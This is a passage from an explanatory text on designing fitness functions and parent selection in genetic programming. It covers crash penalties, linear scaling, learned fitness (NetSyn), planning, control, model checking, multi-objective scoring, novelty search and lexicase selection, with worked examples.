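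The alternative is to let the operation fail, catch the error and give the program a much worse score. Poli and colleagues warn that if invalid programs are very common, too many will have nearly the same terrible fitness, which makes it hard for selection to find good parents. Penalising only the failed case preserves more information. With ordinary division, x² + x + x/x is exactly right on 20 of the 21 toy cases and crashes on the other. With a penalty of 10 for that case, it scores 10 and ranks ahead of x² + 1, but it would be lost from the population if the whole program received the worst possible score.

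If the penalty for a crash were only 1, a program that crashed on every case would score 21 and beat x, which gives a valid answer every time and scores 28.7. The penalty should therefore be larger than the errors that ordinary bad programs make, but finite, because an infinite error on one case makes the total infinite, whatever the program did on the others.

The evaluator also needs a time or step limit for programs with loops, since no general method can determine in advance whether a program will stop. It can treat a program that reaches the limit like one that crashed, or score what the program has done so far, as with the ant's 400 time steps. Raising the limit rejects fewer programs that are correct but slow, but it wastes more computation on every stuck program.

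Poli and colleagues note that many programming languages let integers overflow without raising an error. Adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, gives −2,147,483,648, and the evaluator scores the result like any other answer. A user who doesn't want this has to add a check.

### Scoring the shape of a curve

In symbolic regression, a program can have exactly the right shape and still score badly because it is too high or too steep. For example, x² + x differs from the toy target only by a constant, yet its squared error is 21, almost three times that of x² + 1. Linear scaling, a method that Maarten Keijzer introduced to GP, corrects the offset and slope before scoring. For each program, the evaluator finds the offset a and slope b that minimise

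Σ(yᵢ − a − b·pᵢ)².

It doesn't have to search for them. If p̄ and ȳ are the average output and the average desired output, then

b = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² and a = ȳ − b·p̄.

The program's score is the error that remains after scaling. The program x² + x, for example, gets a perfect 0 because the evaluator adds the missing 1. As *SGP-DT* (2020) explains, GP then does not have to evolve the offset and slope itself.

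Scaling changes the ranking of the four example programs. Both x and x + 1 become x + 1.37, so their squared errors fall from 41.47 and 5.07 to 2.24. The constant 2 becomes 1.37, the average desired output, and its error falls from 18.37 to 9.94. The parabola x² + 1 already has the best offset and slope, so its error stays at 7.70. The program x, which had the largest error, is now tied for the smallest. The parabola, which supplied the squared term, is now further behind x + 1 and has fallen behind x.

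The constant's new score, a squared error of 9.94, is also the worst that any scaled program can get on these cases. *GPTIPS 2* (2014), which describes an open-source GP platform, points out that a scaled program always does at least as well as the naive prediction, which here is the average. This guarantee covers only the cases used for the fit, and on new inputs a scaled program can still do worse than a constant. It also means little when there are very few cases, since with two, any program that returns two different outputs can be scaled to a perfect score.

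Correlation gives the same ranking without fitting a line to each program. *Active Learning in Genetic Programming* (2023) selects programs by R², the square of the correlation between their outputs and the desired ones, and fits the offset and slope only after the search. It reports that in earlier work R² performed better than mean squared error or its square root. In the toy run, R² is 0.77 for both lines and 0.23 for the parabola.

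The value of 0.77 also shows how well a straight line can fit this target. *TSGP-2* (2026) measures a function's linearity by the share of its behaviour that a linear fit explains, and by its categories the toy target is moderately non-linear. The measure depends on the formula's form, its constants and the range of the inputs. For instance, (0.2x + 0.5)² is almost linear over the range the paper considers. A scaled straight line scores almost perfectly on such a target, so a user who wants the true formula needs a strict stopping threshold or cases from a wider range.

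### Learning the score from other programs

Linear scaling can't help with the list program, where the score needs to reflect that sorting was a step forward. Counting the steps a candidate shares with the target program would measure this progress, but if the target were available, there would be no need to evolve anything. Mandal and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how close a candidate is to the target without seeing the target. They describe their system, NetSyn, as the first to use a neural network as the fitness function of a genetic algorithm for writing programs.

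NetSyn's programs are sequences of functions from a language with 41 functions for integers and lists. To train the network, Mandal and colleagues generated 4.2 million random programs of five functions, each with five input-output examples. They paired each of these target programs with another random program and ran the second one on the same inputs, recording the result after every step. The network learned to use the examples, the second program's functions and its intermediate results to predict how close the two programs were. The intermediate results can reveal a correct early step even when a later mistake makes the final output wrong.

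They tried three kinds of target for the network:

- the number of functions that the two programs have in common
- the length of the longest sequence of functions that appears in the same order in both
- the probability that each function in the language occurs in the target program, added up over the functions in the candidate

They compare the four-step program above with a candidate that keeps the positives, doubles them, reverses the list and drops two elements. The candidate shares three functions with the target. They give the second measure as 2, but it is 3 by the usual definition, which allows gaps.

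The tests used 100 new random programs for each length from five to ten functions, with a limit of 3 million candidates per search. NetSyn found between 65% and 97% of the programs, depending on the length and the measure. At length ten, three other neural systems (DeepCoder, PCCoder and RobustFill) found no more than 60%. Searches guided by edit distance always examined more candidates than those guided by either of the first two learned measures. Although NetSyn needed fewer candidates, the three other neural systems usually found their solutions in less time.

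NetSyn also searched locally around its best programs and used predicted probabilities to guide mutation, but most of its success did not depend on these additions. An ordinary genetic algorithm using the learned score for common functions found 92 of the 100 programs of length five. Adding both methods raised that to 94 and increased the share of successful runs from 74% to 85%.

The network was good at recognising programs that were nearly right or almost entirely wrong, but poor at judging those in between. This is a serious weakness in a fitness function, because a search has to pass through partly correct programs to reach a solution. The network also did worse when the target program returned a single integer rather than a list, probably because one number gives less information about how the program works.

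Several variations failed. When the network predicted closeness as a continuous number, its predictions tended towards the median of the training data. A network trained to rank programs directly was no more accurate than one that scored them one by one. Another version used a first network to discard programs it predicted had nothing in common with the target, but this removed enough good programs to lower the success rate.

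The learned score only guided the search. NetSyn accepted a program when it gave the right outputs on the five examples, so a bad prediction could waste time but could not make a wrong output count as right. The training method assumes that a good program resembles one particular target, so a program one step from solving the problem with different functions would count as distant. Both the training and the test programs were random sequences from the same small language, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on programs that people would want to write.

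*Learning-Based Automatic Synthesis of Software Code and Configuration* (Mandal, 2023) presents NetSyn and a second system, Genesys, which has no learned score. Genesys represents a program by continuous parameters and minimises the ordinary error between actual and desired outputs. Mandal acknowledges that, with edit distance and similar measures, a small change in the input can produce a large error, and relies on an optimisation method designed for such rough error surfaces. Later systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use neural networks to write programs rather than to score them.

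## Writing a fitness function when there is no table of right answers

For many tasks, the user can't list a desired output for each input. A delivery plan succeeds if every parcel arrives, and many routes can achieve that. A circuit succeeds if it blocks the right frequencies. A protocol that lets two computers share a printer succeeds only if they never print at the same time, whatever order their steps occur in. The evaluator therefore has to run or analyse each candidate and score its behaviour.

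### Scoring a plan by the state it leaves

Muslea's *SINERGY* describes a planner that uses GP to evolve lists of actions. A fitness case pairs the initial state of a small simulated world with a set of goals. The evaluator sets up the initial state, carries out the plan's actions one by one, and checks the final state. Each type of goal has its own fitness function, and the plan's score is the sum of these functions, which the user can weight by goal type.

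Muslea's example has three locations, two objects and a briefcase. Object 1 and the briefcase start at location 1, and object 2 starts at location 3. The only goal is to get object 1 to location 2. A plan can put an object in the briefcase if both are in the same place, take it out, or move the briefcase with its contents. An action that is impossible in the current state does nothing. The fitness function counts unmet goals.

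| Plan | Actions | Object 1 ends at | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | put object 1 in, take object 1 out | location 1 | 1 |
| Second parent | take object 2 out, move briefcase to location 2 | location 1 | 1 |
| First child | take object 2 out, take object 2 out | location 1 | 1 |
| Second child | put object 1 in, move briefcase to location 2 | location 2 | 0 |

Each parent contains one of the two actions that the solution needs, and crossover happens to join them. The score doesn't reflect this, since both parents get 1, as the useless first child does and an empty plan would. In a problem this small, random recombination soon finds the answer anyway. Counting goals is also more informative when there are more of them. With ten objects to deliver, scores can range from 10 to 0, and SINERGY solved a problem with ten objects, ten locations and five briefcases in generation 136, but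 didn't solve the version with ten briefcases.

The successful plan leaves object 1 inside the briefcase. The goal only requires the object to be at location 2, so the plan is perfect according to the specification. A user who wants the object unpacked has to add that to the goals.

One fitness case is enough here because the plan only has to work in one situation, whereas an artificial ant should be able to follow any trail.

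### Replacing a count with a distance

Counting goals doesn't work well when there is only one goal and it is far away. In Muslea's robot problems, a robot must cross a grid, sometimes pushing blocks out of its way. On a 100-by-100 grid, almost every random plan stops short of the far corner, so nearly the whole population would get the same score. Muslea instead used the Manhattan distance, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the robot's final position and its destination. The distance from corner to corner is 198, and each step toward the destination reduces it by 1.

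With 200 plans per generation, SINERGY found a plan for crossing the empty grid in generation 317. It needed until generation 353 to solve a version in which 18 blocks completely obstructed the way and the robot had to make two complicated sequences of pushes. Muslea reports that SINERGY could handle problems 10 to 100 times larger than those solved by UCPOP, a conventional planner, although UCPOP was faster on most easy problems. The comparison is between two whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of SINERGY's advantage came from the distance score.

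The distance also doesn't account for the blocks. A robot that stops one cell from its destination, behind a block it can no longer move, scores 1. One that stops 20 cells away with a clear path scores 20, although it is much closer to succeeding. A bad push can make the problem unsolvable without changing the robot's distance score.

Once the robot arrives, its distance from the goal is 0, however long the journey was. On one grid, the first successful plan used 293 actions, when 206 would have been enough. SINERGY later found a plan with 216. A score based only on distance gives these plans the same value, so a user who cares about length needs to include it in the score.

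Distance would be of limited help in the briefcase problem. Object 1 ends where it started under both parent plans, so measuring its distance from location 2 would not separate them. Giving credit for bringing the briefcase closer to location 2 would make the second parent score better, but it would also rank an empty briefcase at location 2 above one at location 1 with object 1 inside. The loaded briefcase is only one action from success, while the empty one needs three because it has to go back, collect the object and return. The ideal score would be the number of actions still needed, but computing that number means solving the planning problem.

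### Averaging over simulated episodes

A controller must handle many situations, including ones that the user can't foresee. Users usually run it in a simulator several times and average the results. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to evolve Python programs that land a simulated spacecraft. Eight numbers describe the craft's position, speed, angle and so on, and at each step the program either fires one of three engines or does nothing. The simulator gives 100 to 140 points for a precise landing, subtracts 100 for a crash and deducts points for fuel use.

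If Rₖ is the total reward in episode k, a program's fitness over K episodes is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K)/K.

Higher is better, and K was 10. A language model wrote the new programs. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of prompting it, then ran the best one for longer. They also trained a neural network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. They counted an episode as a success if its total reward was at least 200.

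| Method | Average reward | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −200 | 0% |
| EoH prompts | 6.2 | 16% |
| FunSearch prompts | 9.1 | 22% |
| EvoEngineer prompts | 66.6 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | 143.6 | 70% |
| Neural network (PPO) | 214 | 60% |

The neural network has a higher average reward, but the evolved program succeeds more often, so which one is better depends on the measure. If 70% of the evolved program's episodes reached at least 200 points, the other 30% averaged at most 12, so it did very badly when it failed. Selection used the average reward, so the evolved program scored lower than the neural network on the measure that guided its evolution. Guo and colleagues suggest that the success rate may matter more when a task is either done or not done.

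The 70% is not strong evidence of an advantage, though, because the paper gives no spread for it. If the rates came from ten episodes each, as the fitness scores did, the difference is a single episode. Like a count of hits, the success rate would have been a poor guide early in the search, whereas the average reward can distinguish a gentle crash from a violent one.

Averages over a few episodes are noisy. If rewards vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 100, an average of ten has a standard error of about 32. Among 200 equally good programs, the luckiest would score about 87 points too high on average, and selection would favour it. Testing every program from the same ten starting positions makes the comparison fairer, but programs can then adapt to those ten. Retesting the leading programs on fresh episodes is a safeguard that takes little extra computation, but it doesn't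 help with behaviour that works only because of a flaw in the simulator.

The experiment also showed that an evaluator can return more than a score. The EvoEngineer prompts included episode statistics, an analysis of how programs failed, and hints about the task. With the same budget of about 45 calls to the language model, they led to a much higher average reward than the other two methods. The five EvoEngineer runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 56), so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But it makes sense that the extra information would help, because a language model can't tell from a score of −100 that the craft was descending too fast near the ground. Conventional GP varies programs at random, so it can't use such an explanation.

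### Requirements on every possible run

Some requirements apply to every possible run of a program, and testing a sample of runs cannot establish that the program meets them. Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, applied GP to the mutual exclusion problem, in which two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. They evolved the code that each process runs just before and just after its critical section, which is the code that uses the resource. The steps of the two processes can interleave in many ways, and a fault may appear in only a few of them.

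A model checker examines all possible executions of a program with a finite number of states. Katz and Peled wrote the specification as a set of properties for it to check:

- The two processes are never in the critical section together.
- A process that leaves the critical section eventually finishes its exit code.
- A process that wants to enter can do so if the other isn't trying to.
- If both want to enter, at least one eventually does.
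- In a stricter version, every process that wants to enter eventually does.

A model checker normally reports only whether a program satisfies a property, which gives a search very little guidance. Katz and Peled's version grades each property on four levels. At the lowest level, every execution violates the property. At the second, some executions satisfy it. At the third, an execution violates it only if the program makes infinitely many choices that avoid a path to success. At the highest, every execution satisfies it.

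Adding up these grades would reward a program with no entry code. Such a program lets both processes in at any time, so it satisfies every property about getting in but fails the first property, the main requirement. Katz and Peled therefore give no credit for those properties until the first one holds. The first property is not enough by itself, because a program that blocks both processes forever satisfies it. Even an exhaustive check covers only the properties that the user wrote down.

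Each run started with 150 programs and used mutation without crossover for up to 2,000 iterations. Many runs first reached programs that never deadlocked but could leave one process waiting forever. One such program scored 94.34 (higher is better) and later evolved into one that scored 96.70 and satisfied every property. The later program resembled Dekker's algorithm, a classic solution from the 1960s. With extra primitives that let the two processes behave slightly differently, the system also found two algorithms that Katz and Peled say may be simpler than Peterson's, another well-known solution.

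For programs without loops, they replaced the model checker with a solver, a tool that searches for an input satisfying a logical formula. Let φ describe the permitted inputs, η the program's behaviour and ψ the required result. The solver tests two formulas:

- φ ∧ η ∧ ψ: is there an input for which the program is right?
- φ ∧ η ∧ ¬ψ: is there an input for which it is wrong?

The answers give three levels: wrong for every input, right for some, and right for all. The middle level is very wide, as one task shows. The task was to average two whole numbers, rounding down, without letting the sum overflow. An early candidate added the numbers and halved the result, but with unsigned 32-bit numbers the sum overflows for about half of all pairs. The next candidate halved each number first, which gives the wrong answer only when both are odd, a quarter of all pairs. Both candidates are at the middle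 level, and so is any program that is right for just one pair. Katz and Peled therefore also scored programs on test inputs that earlier candidates had failed, and the system went on to find a correct program. The tests helped guide the search, and the solver was still used to check whether a program was correct.

### When the score is almost the goal itself

In some mathematical searches, the user can measure the desired object directly. One example is the search for large cap sets. The points are strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, and a cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. For n = 2, the points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be for each n, so the natural fitness function is the number of points in the set.

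According to Guo and colleagues, FunSearch found constructions that improved the known bounds for this problem. It evolves a function that ranks the points. A fixed routine then adds points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The score is the size of the resulting set. AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches often use the same kind of evaluator.

Overfitting is hardly a concern here, because a large cap set is a valid result even if the program that built it is useless for any other n. A controller, by contrast, may work on ten simulated landings and fail on an eleventh. The score is still only as reliable as the evaluator's check, which has to count distinct points. If the evaluator rejected a list only when three entries added up to multiples of 3 in every position, a program could double its score by listing each point of a cap set twice, because two copies of one point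 and a copy of another never add up that way.

A score can define the goal well but give little guidance on how to reach it. Two cap sets with 20 points get the same score, even if only one has room for another point.

### Combining several aims

Most designs have to satisfy several requirements at once. In *Automated Multi-Domain Engineering Design Through Linear Graphs and Genetic Programming* (McCormick, Lang and de Silva, 2021), the candidates were electronic filters. The evaluator simulated each circuit over a range of frequencies and compared its output voltage with the ideal, which was the full input voltage at frequencies the filter should pass and zero at the others. It added up the absolute errors and gave a large penalty to any circuit it couldn't simulate.

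A band-pass filter lets through only a narrow band of frequencies, so errors in that band would make up a small part of the total. McCormick and colleagues squared these errors to give them more influence. Reducing an error of size e by a small amount reduces its square by about 2e times that amount, so squaring increases the band's influence when e is above 0.5 and decreases it when e is below 0.5. The effect therefore depends on the unit of measurement and shrinks as the circuit improves. Multiplying the band's errors by a fixed number would avoid both problems.

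A weighted sum multiplies each measure by a fixed number and adds the results. Consider four imaginary landing controllers, with w as the weight on crashes and lower scores better:

| Controller | Crashes per 100 landings | Fuel (kg) | Score with w = 2 | Score with w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 90 | 94 | **110** |
| B | 10 | 40 | **60** | 140 |
| C | 6 | 70 | 82 | 130 |
| D | 12 | 80 | 104 | 200 |

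A weight of 2 means that avoiding one crash is worth 2 kg of fuel. The user has to decide how much fuel avoiding a crash is worth before seeing what the search can achieve. Controller C, the compromise, doesn't come first with any weight. At w = 6.25, controllers A and B tie with a score of 102.5 each, and C scores 107.5.

The alternative is Pareto comparison, in which one program dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B and C both dominate D, but none of A, B and C dominates another of the three. A GP system can favor parents that fewer programs dominate, then give the user all the undominated programs at the end. The user can then choose C after seeing how A and B compare with it on each measure.

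Pareto comparison becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. If two programs' results were random and independent, the chance that the first was better on every measure would be one in four with two measures but one in 65,536 with 16. Almost every program would then be undominated, so selection would have little basis for choosing between them. Poli and colleagues describe work by Koza and others that designed electrical circuits using 16 measures, combined into a single score in which many counted only as penalties for results outside an acceptable range. Keeping the measures separate is more practical in a search for sensor-network protocols with only four: how many nodes had learned which node was the relay, code size, memory and number of transmissions.

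If one aim clearly comes first, the score can have stages. In another circuit-design system that Poli and colleagues describe, a circuit's score was the percentage of output bits it got right. Only circuits that got every bit right earned extra points for using fewer gates, so a small circuit with errors could never beat a large correct one. Ensuring this with weights would take careful tuning.

### Charging for size

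GP programs often grow much larger during a run without a matching improvement in fitness, a problem known as bloat. Large programs are slower to run and harder to understand, but fitness cases only test behaviour, so they can't favour small ones. The user has to add that preference, called parsimony pressure, usually as a penalty per node.

The penalty per node is easy to set too high. In the toy run, the winning tree for x² + x + 1 had 7 nodes and an error of 0. The tree for x + 1 has 3 nodes and an error of 7.7, and the constant 1 has a single node and an error of 11.0. With a penalty of 2 per node, the correct formula scores 14, the line 13.7 and the constant 13. Lower scores are better, so this ranks the three in reverse order of accuracy. With a penalty of 0.01, the correct formula ranks first by a wide margin. But if the run's stopping threshold of 0.1 applied to the combined score,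 it would reject a correct tree with 11 nodes, so the threshold should apply to the error alone.

Katz and Peled handled this by subtracting a small penalty for length but accepting any program that satisfied every property, whatever its score. When the program that scored 94.34 gained an extra line, the penalty lowered its fitness slightly, but a later mutation to a loop condition made the program correct. A larger penalty might have eliminated the longer version before that mutation occurred.

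A safer way to favour small programs is to use size only to break ties between programs with equal or nearly equal fitness. The system can also start rewarding smaller programs that still fit the cases only after it has found a good one. Treating size as a separate measure in Pareto comparison avoids having to choose how heavily to penalise size, but a one-node program is hard to dominate because no program is smaller. Poli and colleagues describe several methods for stopping tiny programs from taking over the population.

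### When an accurate score misleads the search

A fitness function defines success and guides the search by ranking programs that have not succeeded yet. The number of pellets an artificial ant eats defines success almost perfectly, since the user wants an ant that eats all 89. But an ant that eats 60 pellets is not necessarily a better parent than one that eats 40.

Suppose a robot starts at position 0 in a corridor and has to reach an exit at position 10. A wall blocks the corridor at 8, and the only way around it starts at an opening at −3. A robot that drives straight to the wall is 2 from the exit, while one that finds the opening is 13 away. If the score is the distance to the exit, selection will favour the robot at the wall and tend to eliminate the one at the opening. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the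 same effect in a maze with dead ends, where rewarding closeness to the goal removes the intermediate solutions that a successful robot must evolve from. Researchers call a fitness function like this deceptive.

Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Efficiently Evolving Programs Through The Search For Novelty*, tested a radical remedy in GP. Their method, novelty search, ignores the objective when it selects parents and rewards programs for behaving differently from earlier ones. To measure novelty, the system keeps an archive of past behaviours and computes a program's average distance from its k nearest neighbours there. *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining novelty with objectives, gives the formula as

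ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours. Suppose the archive for the corridor contains robots that stopped at 0, 6, 7 and 8, and k is 3. Another robot that stops at 8 is 0, 1 and 2 from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1. The robot that stops at −3 is 3, 9 and 10 away, so its novelty is about 7.3 and it is much more likely to become a parent.

Lehman and Stanley compared GP guided by novelty with GP guided by fitness on two tasks, a deceptive maze and the artificial ant. Novelty search did better on both, even though it never selected programs by their distance to the exit or the number of pellets they ate. It also produced smaller trees in every variation of the tasks, without any penalty for size. The ant result is more striking because the pellet count is the goal itself, while distance to the exit is only a rough measure of progress through the maze.

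*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that this difficulty is general and that more ambitious objectives give less useful guidance. For example, a score for a two-legged robot may reward falling as far forward as possible, which has little to do with learning to walk. Novelty search instead rewards each new way of falling, until the robot can only do something new by staying upright. The paper also cites Picbreeder, a website where users evolve images by picking the ones they like. Users have found recognisable faces, cars and butterflies there, usually by evolving them from images that looked like something else. When researchers set some of these images as targets, the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because users could keep any attractive image that turned up, while the algorithm had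 to reproduce a particular one. It still supports the narrower claim that similarity to a target can be a bad guide to reaching it.

Novelty search still needs the user to specify which differences in behaviour count. If the evaluator records only where a robot stops in a maze, there are few possible behaviours, and trying new ones soon covers the maze. If it records the whole path, any small change in the path counts as new. Lehman and Stanley explain the method's success by arguing that there are only so many ways to behave, but this isn't true of every task. A program tested on 100 true-or-false cases can produce 2^100 different lists of answers, nearly all of them wrong. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019) found that novelty search had very little success at program synthesis, where the aim is to evolve general-purpose code from examples.

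The two kinds of guidance can be combined. According to the same paper, earlier studies of deceptive problems got good results from a weighted sum of novelty and fitness, and from treating them as separate objectives. Lowering the novelty scores of the less fit half of the population did not work well, perhaps because that half often contained the programs needed as intermediate steps. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that no method can overcome deception in every problem. In the 2019 comparison on program synthesis, the best results came from measuring novelty separately on each fitness case and using it alongside the errors to choose parents.

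## Choosing parents from results on many cases

A GP system needs a single score to rank programs, but it can choose parents without ranking them. It already has each program's error on every fitness case and can use those errors directly. The method matters because the same errors can make a program the most likely parent under one method and rule it out under another.

The table shows an example population of four programs and their absolute errors on three cases. The last three columns give each program's chance of becoming a parent on a single draw.

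| Program | Errors on cases 1, 2 and 3 | Sum | Fitness-proportionate | Tournament of two | Lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 34% | 44% | 0% |
| P2 | 0, 5, 5 | 10 | 21% | 12.5% | 33% |
| P3 | 5, 0, 4 | 9 | 24% | 31% | 33% |
| P4 | 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 21% | 12.5% | 33% |

### Selecting on a summed score

Under fitness-proportionate selection, a program's chance of being chosen as a parent is its normalized fitness, which is its share of the population's total adjusted fitness. Adjusted fitness is 1/7 for P1, 1/10 for P3, and 1/11 for each of P2 and P4, so P1 is the most likely to be chosen, but not by much.

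In tournament selection, if N programs have no ties and each tournament draws k of them, with repeats allowed, the program ranked i wins with probability

[(N − i + 1)^k − (N − i)^k] / N^k.

Larger tournaments favour the leader more. With seven draws instead of two, P1's chance rises to 87%, and P2 and P4 together have less than 1%. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019) calculated in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* that, in a population of 1,000, tournaments of seven take 52% of parents from the best 100 programs and 0.8% from the worse half.

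Both methods prefer P1 because it has the lowest sum. But P1 isn't perfect on any case, while each of the other programs is perfect on one. The sum also gives P2 and P4 the same score, although they succeed on different cases. One large error can hide a success. In an example from Helmuth and colleagues, a program has an error of only 0.01 on one case but crashes on another, which adds a penalty of 1,000,000. Its total is 1,000,103.01, against 27.5 for a program that is mediocre on all three cases. GP researchers call programs like the first specialists and programs like the second generalists.

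La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues object in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017) that summing a program's results over all cases treats every case as equally informative. If nearly every program passes the easy cases and only one passes a hard case, selecting parents by the sum may well lose that program.

### Filtering by one case at a time

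Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Amherst College, proposed lexicase selection in 2012. To choose one parent, the system does the following:

1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the fitness cases.
2. Take the next case in the shuffled order and find the lowest error on it within the pool.
3. Remove every program with a higher error on that case.
4. If one program remains, make it the parent. If several remain, go back to step 2, or pick one of them at random if there are no cases left.

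The system shuffles the cases again for each new parent. In the example, if case 1 comes first, the lowest error is 0 and only P2 survives. If case 2 comes first, only P3 survives, and if case 3 comes first, only P4 survives. Each case is equally likely to come first, so each specialist becomes a parent a third of the time. P1 is second best on every case, so it never becomes a parent.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the programs have these errors. Suppose case 1 tests a negative input, case 2 tests zero and case 3 tests a positive input, and the correct program treats the three differently. P2 may then contain working code for negative inputs, P3 for zero and P4 for positive ones, and crossover might join these pieces. P1 may be a compromise with no correct part.

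But suppose instead that P1 is the correct formula plus 2. A single mutation could fix it, while P2, P3 and P4 may be curves of quite the wrong shape that happen to cross the target at one point each. Lexicase selection would then throw away the best program in the population. The errors alone can't tell the user which of these situations applies. (Linear scaling would help here, since it would remove P1's offset before selection.)

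Lexicase selection can also lose a useful program when the cases don't show what it is good at, as would happen in the toy run. The parabola x² + 1, which led to the solution, doesn't beat the line x + 1 on any of the 21 cases, so lexicase would never choose it. Lexicase would choose the line 78% of the time and the constant 2 the other 22%. If the user added cases at −2 and 2, the parabola's chance of being chosen would rise to about 5%.

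The method is also only a way of choosing parents. A specialist is not useful as the final answer, so at the end of a run La Cava and colleagues still return the program with the lowest mean squared error.

### Removing the specialists

Lexicase selection had outperformed tournament selection in several studies of program synthesis, but this didn't show that the specialists were responsible. Helmuth and colleagues had one suggestive case from earlier work, a run on a text-editing problem in which 45 different solutions appeared in the same generation, all children of the same parent. That parent was in the worst quarter of its generation by total error, and the grandparent was near the bottom of its own.

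To test the idea, the researchers sorted each generation by total error and let only the best programs compete to become parents, varying the share from 10% to 100% of the population in steps of 10 percentage points. They used eight programming exercises from introductory textbooks, with 1,000 programs and up to 300 generations per run, and repeated the experiment with tournaments of seven programs. A run counted as a success if its program passed all the fitness cases and then a larger set of unseen ones.

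With lexicase selection, the number of successes fell significantly on all eight problems as the filter became stricter. Tournament selection showed no significant relationship between the filter's strictness and the number of successes on any of them. On seven of the eight, discarding 90% of the population made no significant difference to tournament selection.

Without the filter, lexicase took 7.9% of its parents from the worse half of the population and tournament selection took 3.3%. (Tournament selection exceeded its theoretical 0.8% because many programs had tied scores.) Losing this fairly small group of parents was enough to reduce lexicase's success, which seems like good evidence that programs with poor totals matter. It isn't quite proof that specialisation is what matters, because the filter also leaves fewer programs to choose from, and tournament selection is a weak control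 because it rarely picks the programs that the filter removes.

Greater similarity among the programs does not seem to fully explain why the success rate dropped with stricter filtering. Behaviour usually became less varied as the filter tightened, but on a problem that asks for the average of a list of numbers, it became more varied, down to a 30% survival rate, and the success rate still dropped.

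### Rewarding rare successes

Implicit fitness sharing is an older way of protecting programs that solve unusual cases. The system divides each case's fixed reward equally among the programs that solve it. A program's score is the sum of its shares, and the system selects on that score in the usual way. In the example with four programs, each specialist would get a full point for the case it alone solves and P1 would get nothing, so fitness sharing would also favour the specialists.

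The methods differ when few programs solve a particular combination of cases. Suppose there are 100 programs and ten pass-or-fail cases. Fifty programs solve case A and fifty solve case B, but only one solves both, and it solves no other case. Its share of the credit is 1/50 for each case, or 0.04 in total. A program that solves three other cases, each also solved by fifty programs, gets 0.06 and beats it in every tournament where the two meet. Under lexicase, the program that solves both A and B always becomes the parent when A and B are the first two cases in the shuffle, in either order, which happens one time in 45. Its chance of selection is therefore at least 2.2%, more than twice the average for a population of 100.

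In *Particularity*, Spector, Ding and Boldi (2023) give this inability to reward rare combinations as one explanation for lexicase's better results. They cite a 2015 study by Helmuth, Spector and James Matheson in which lexicase solved problems more successfully than fitness sharing did.

### Errors that are real numbers

In symbolic regression, two different formulas rarely have exactly the same error on a case. The first case in the shuffled order therefore usually eliminates every program but one, and lexicase selects that program without using the remaining cases. La Cava and colleagues give this as the reason ordinary lexicase can do worse than traditional methods on such problems.

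Epsilon-lexicase selection relaxes step 3. A program stays in the pool if its error on the case is no more than the lowest error plus a margin, ε. La Cava and colleagues calculate the margin separately for each case t, from all the errors eₜ on it:

εₜ = median(|eₜ − median(eₜ)|).

The margin shrinks as the population's errors on a case become more alike. In the *static* version, the system calculates both the lowest error and the margin once per generation, from the whole population. The *semi-dynamic* version uses the lowest error among the programs still in the pool, and the *dynamic* version also recalculates the margin from that pool.

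On case 1 of the example, the errors are 2, 0, 5 and 5. Their median is 3.5, and the distances from it are 1.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so the margin ε, which is the median distance, is 1.5. P1 is still eliminated because its error of 2 is more than 1.5 above the lowest error, 0. The margin is also 1.5 on the other two cases, and the four programs have the same chances of selection as before. With a fixed margin of 2, however, P1 would survive every case and always become the parent.

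Squaring the errors has the same effect. Ordinary lexicase is unaffected because the programs keep the same order on each case. Under epsilon-lexicase, the errors on case 1 become 4, 0, 25 and 25, and the formula gives a margin of 10.5. P1 now passes easily and becomes the parent every time in all three versions of the method. A population of four exaggerates the effect, but the choice between absolute and squared errors matters under epsilon-lexicase.

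A badly chosen margin may also have worsened some of the runs in *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* by Hernandez, Chang and colleagues (2026), who asked language models to write the code that selects parents. Without access to research papers, GPT-4o always wrote tournament selection. With access, it mostly wrote epsilon-lexicase, but it never used the median formula and usually fixed ε at 0.1 or less. In earlier tests on the same data sets, the best fixed values were 1 or 5. On a problem about heating buildings, the median error rose from 15 to 52. Some of the generated code used ordinary lexicase, so the margin may not explain the whole increase. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, list a newer variant that instead sets the threshold at each filter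 by minimising variance.

In the same study, Hernandez and colleagues compared epsilon-lexicase, using the median formula, with tournaments of three. They ran each method 21 times on each of six sets of real data. Epsilon-lexicase had significantly lower error on five sets, and there was no significant difference on the sixth.

A larger comparison is less favourable. Geiger, Sobania and Rothlauf (2024), in *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP*, tested 26 regression problems with 30 runs each. When the system used every case in every generation, epsilon-lexicase had a lower median error than tournaments of five on 12 of the 13 synthetic problems, but tournament selection did better on nine of the 13 real-world problems. Some of the gaps were small, but the difference between the two sets of problems is a reason not to rely on artificial test functions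 alone when choosing a selection method.

### Estimating the chances directly

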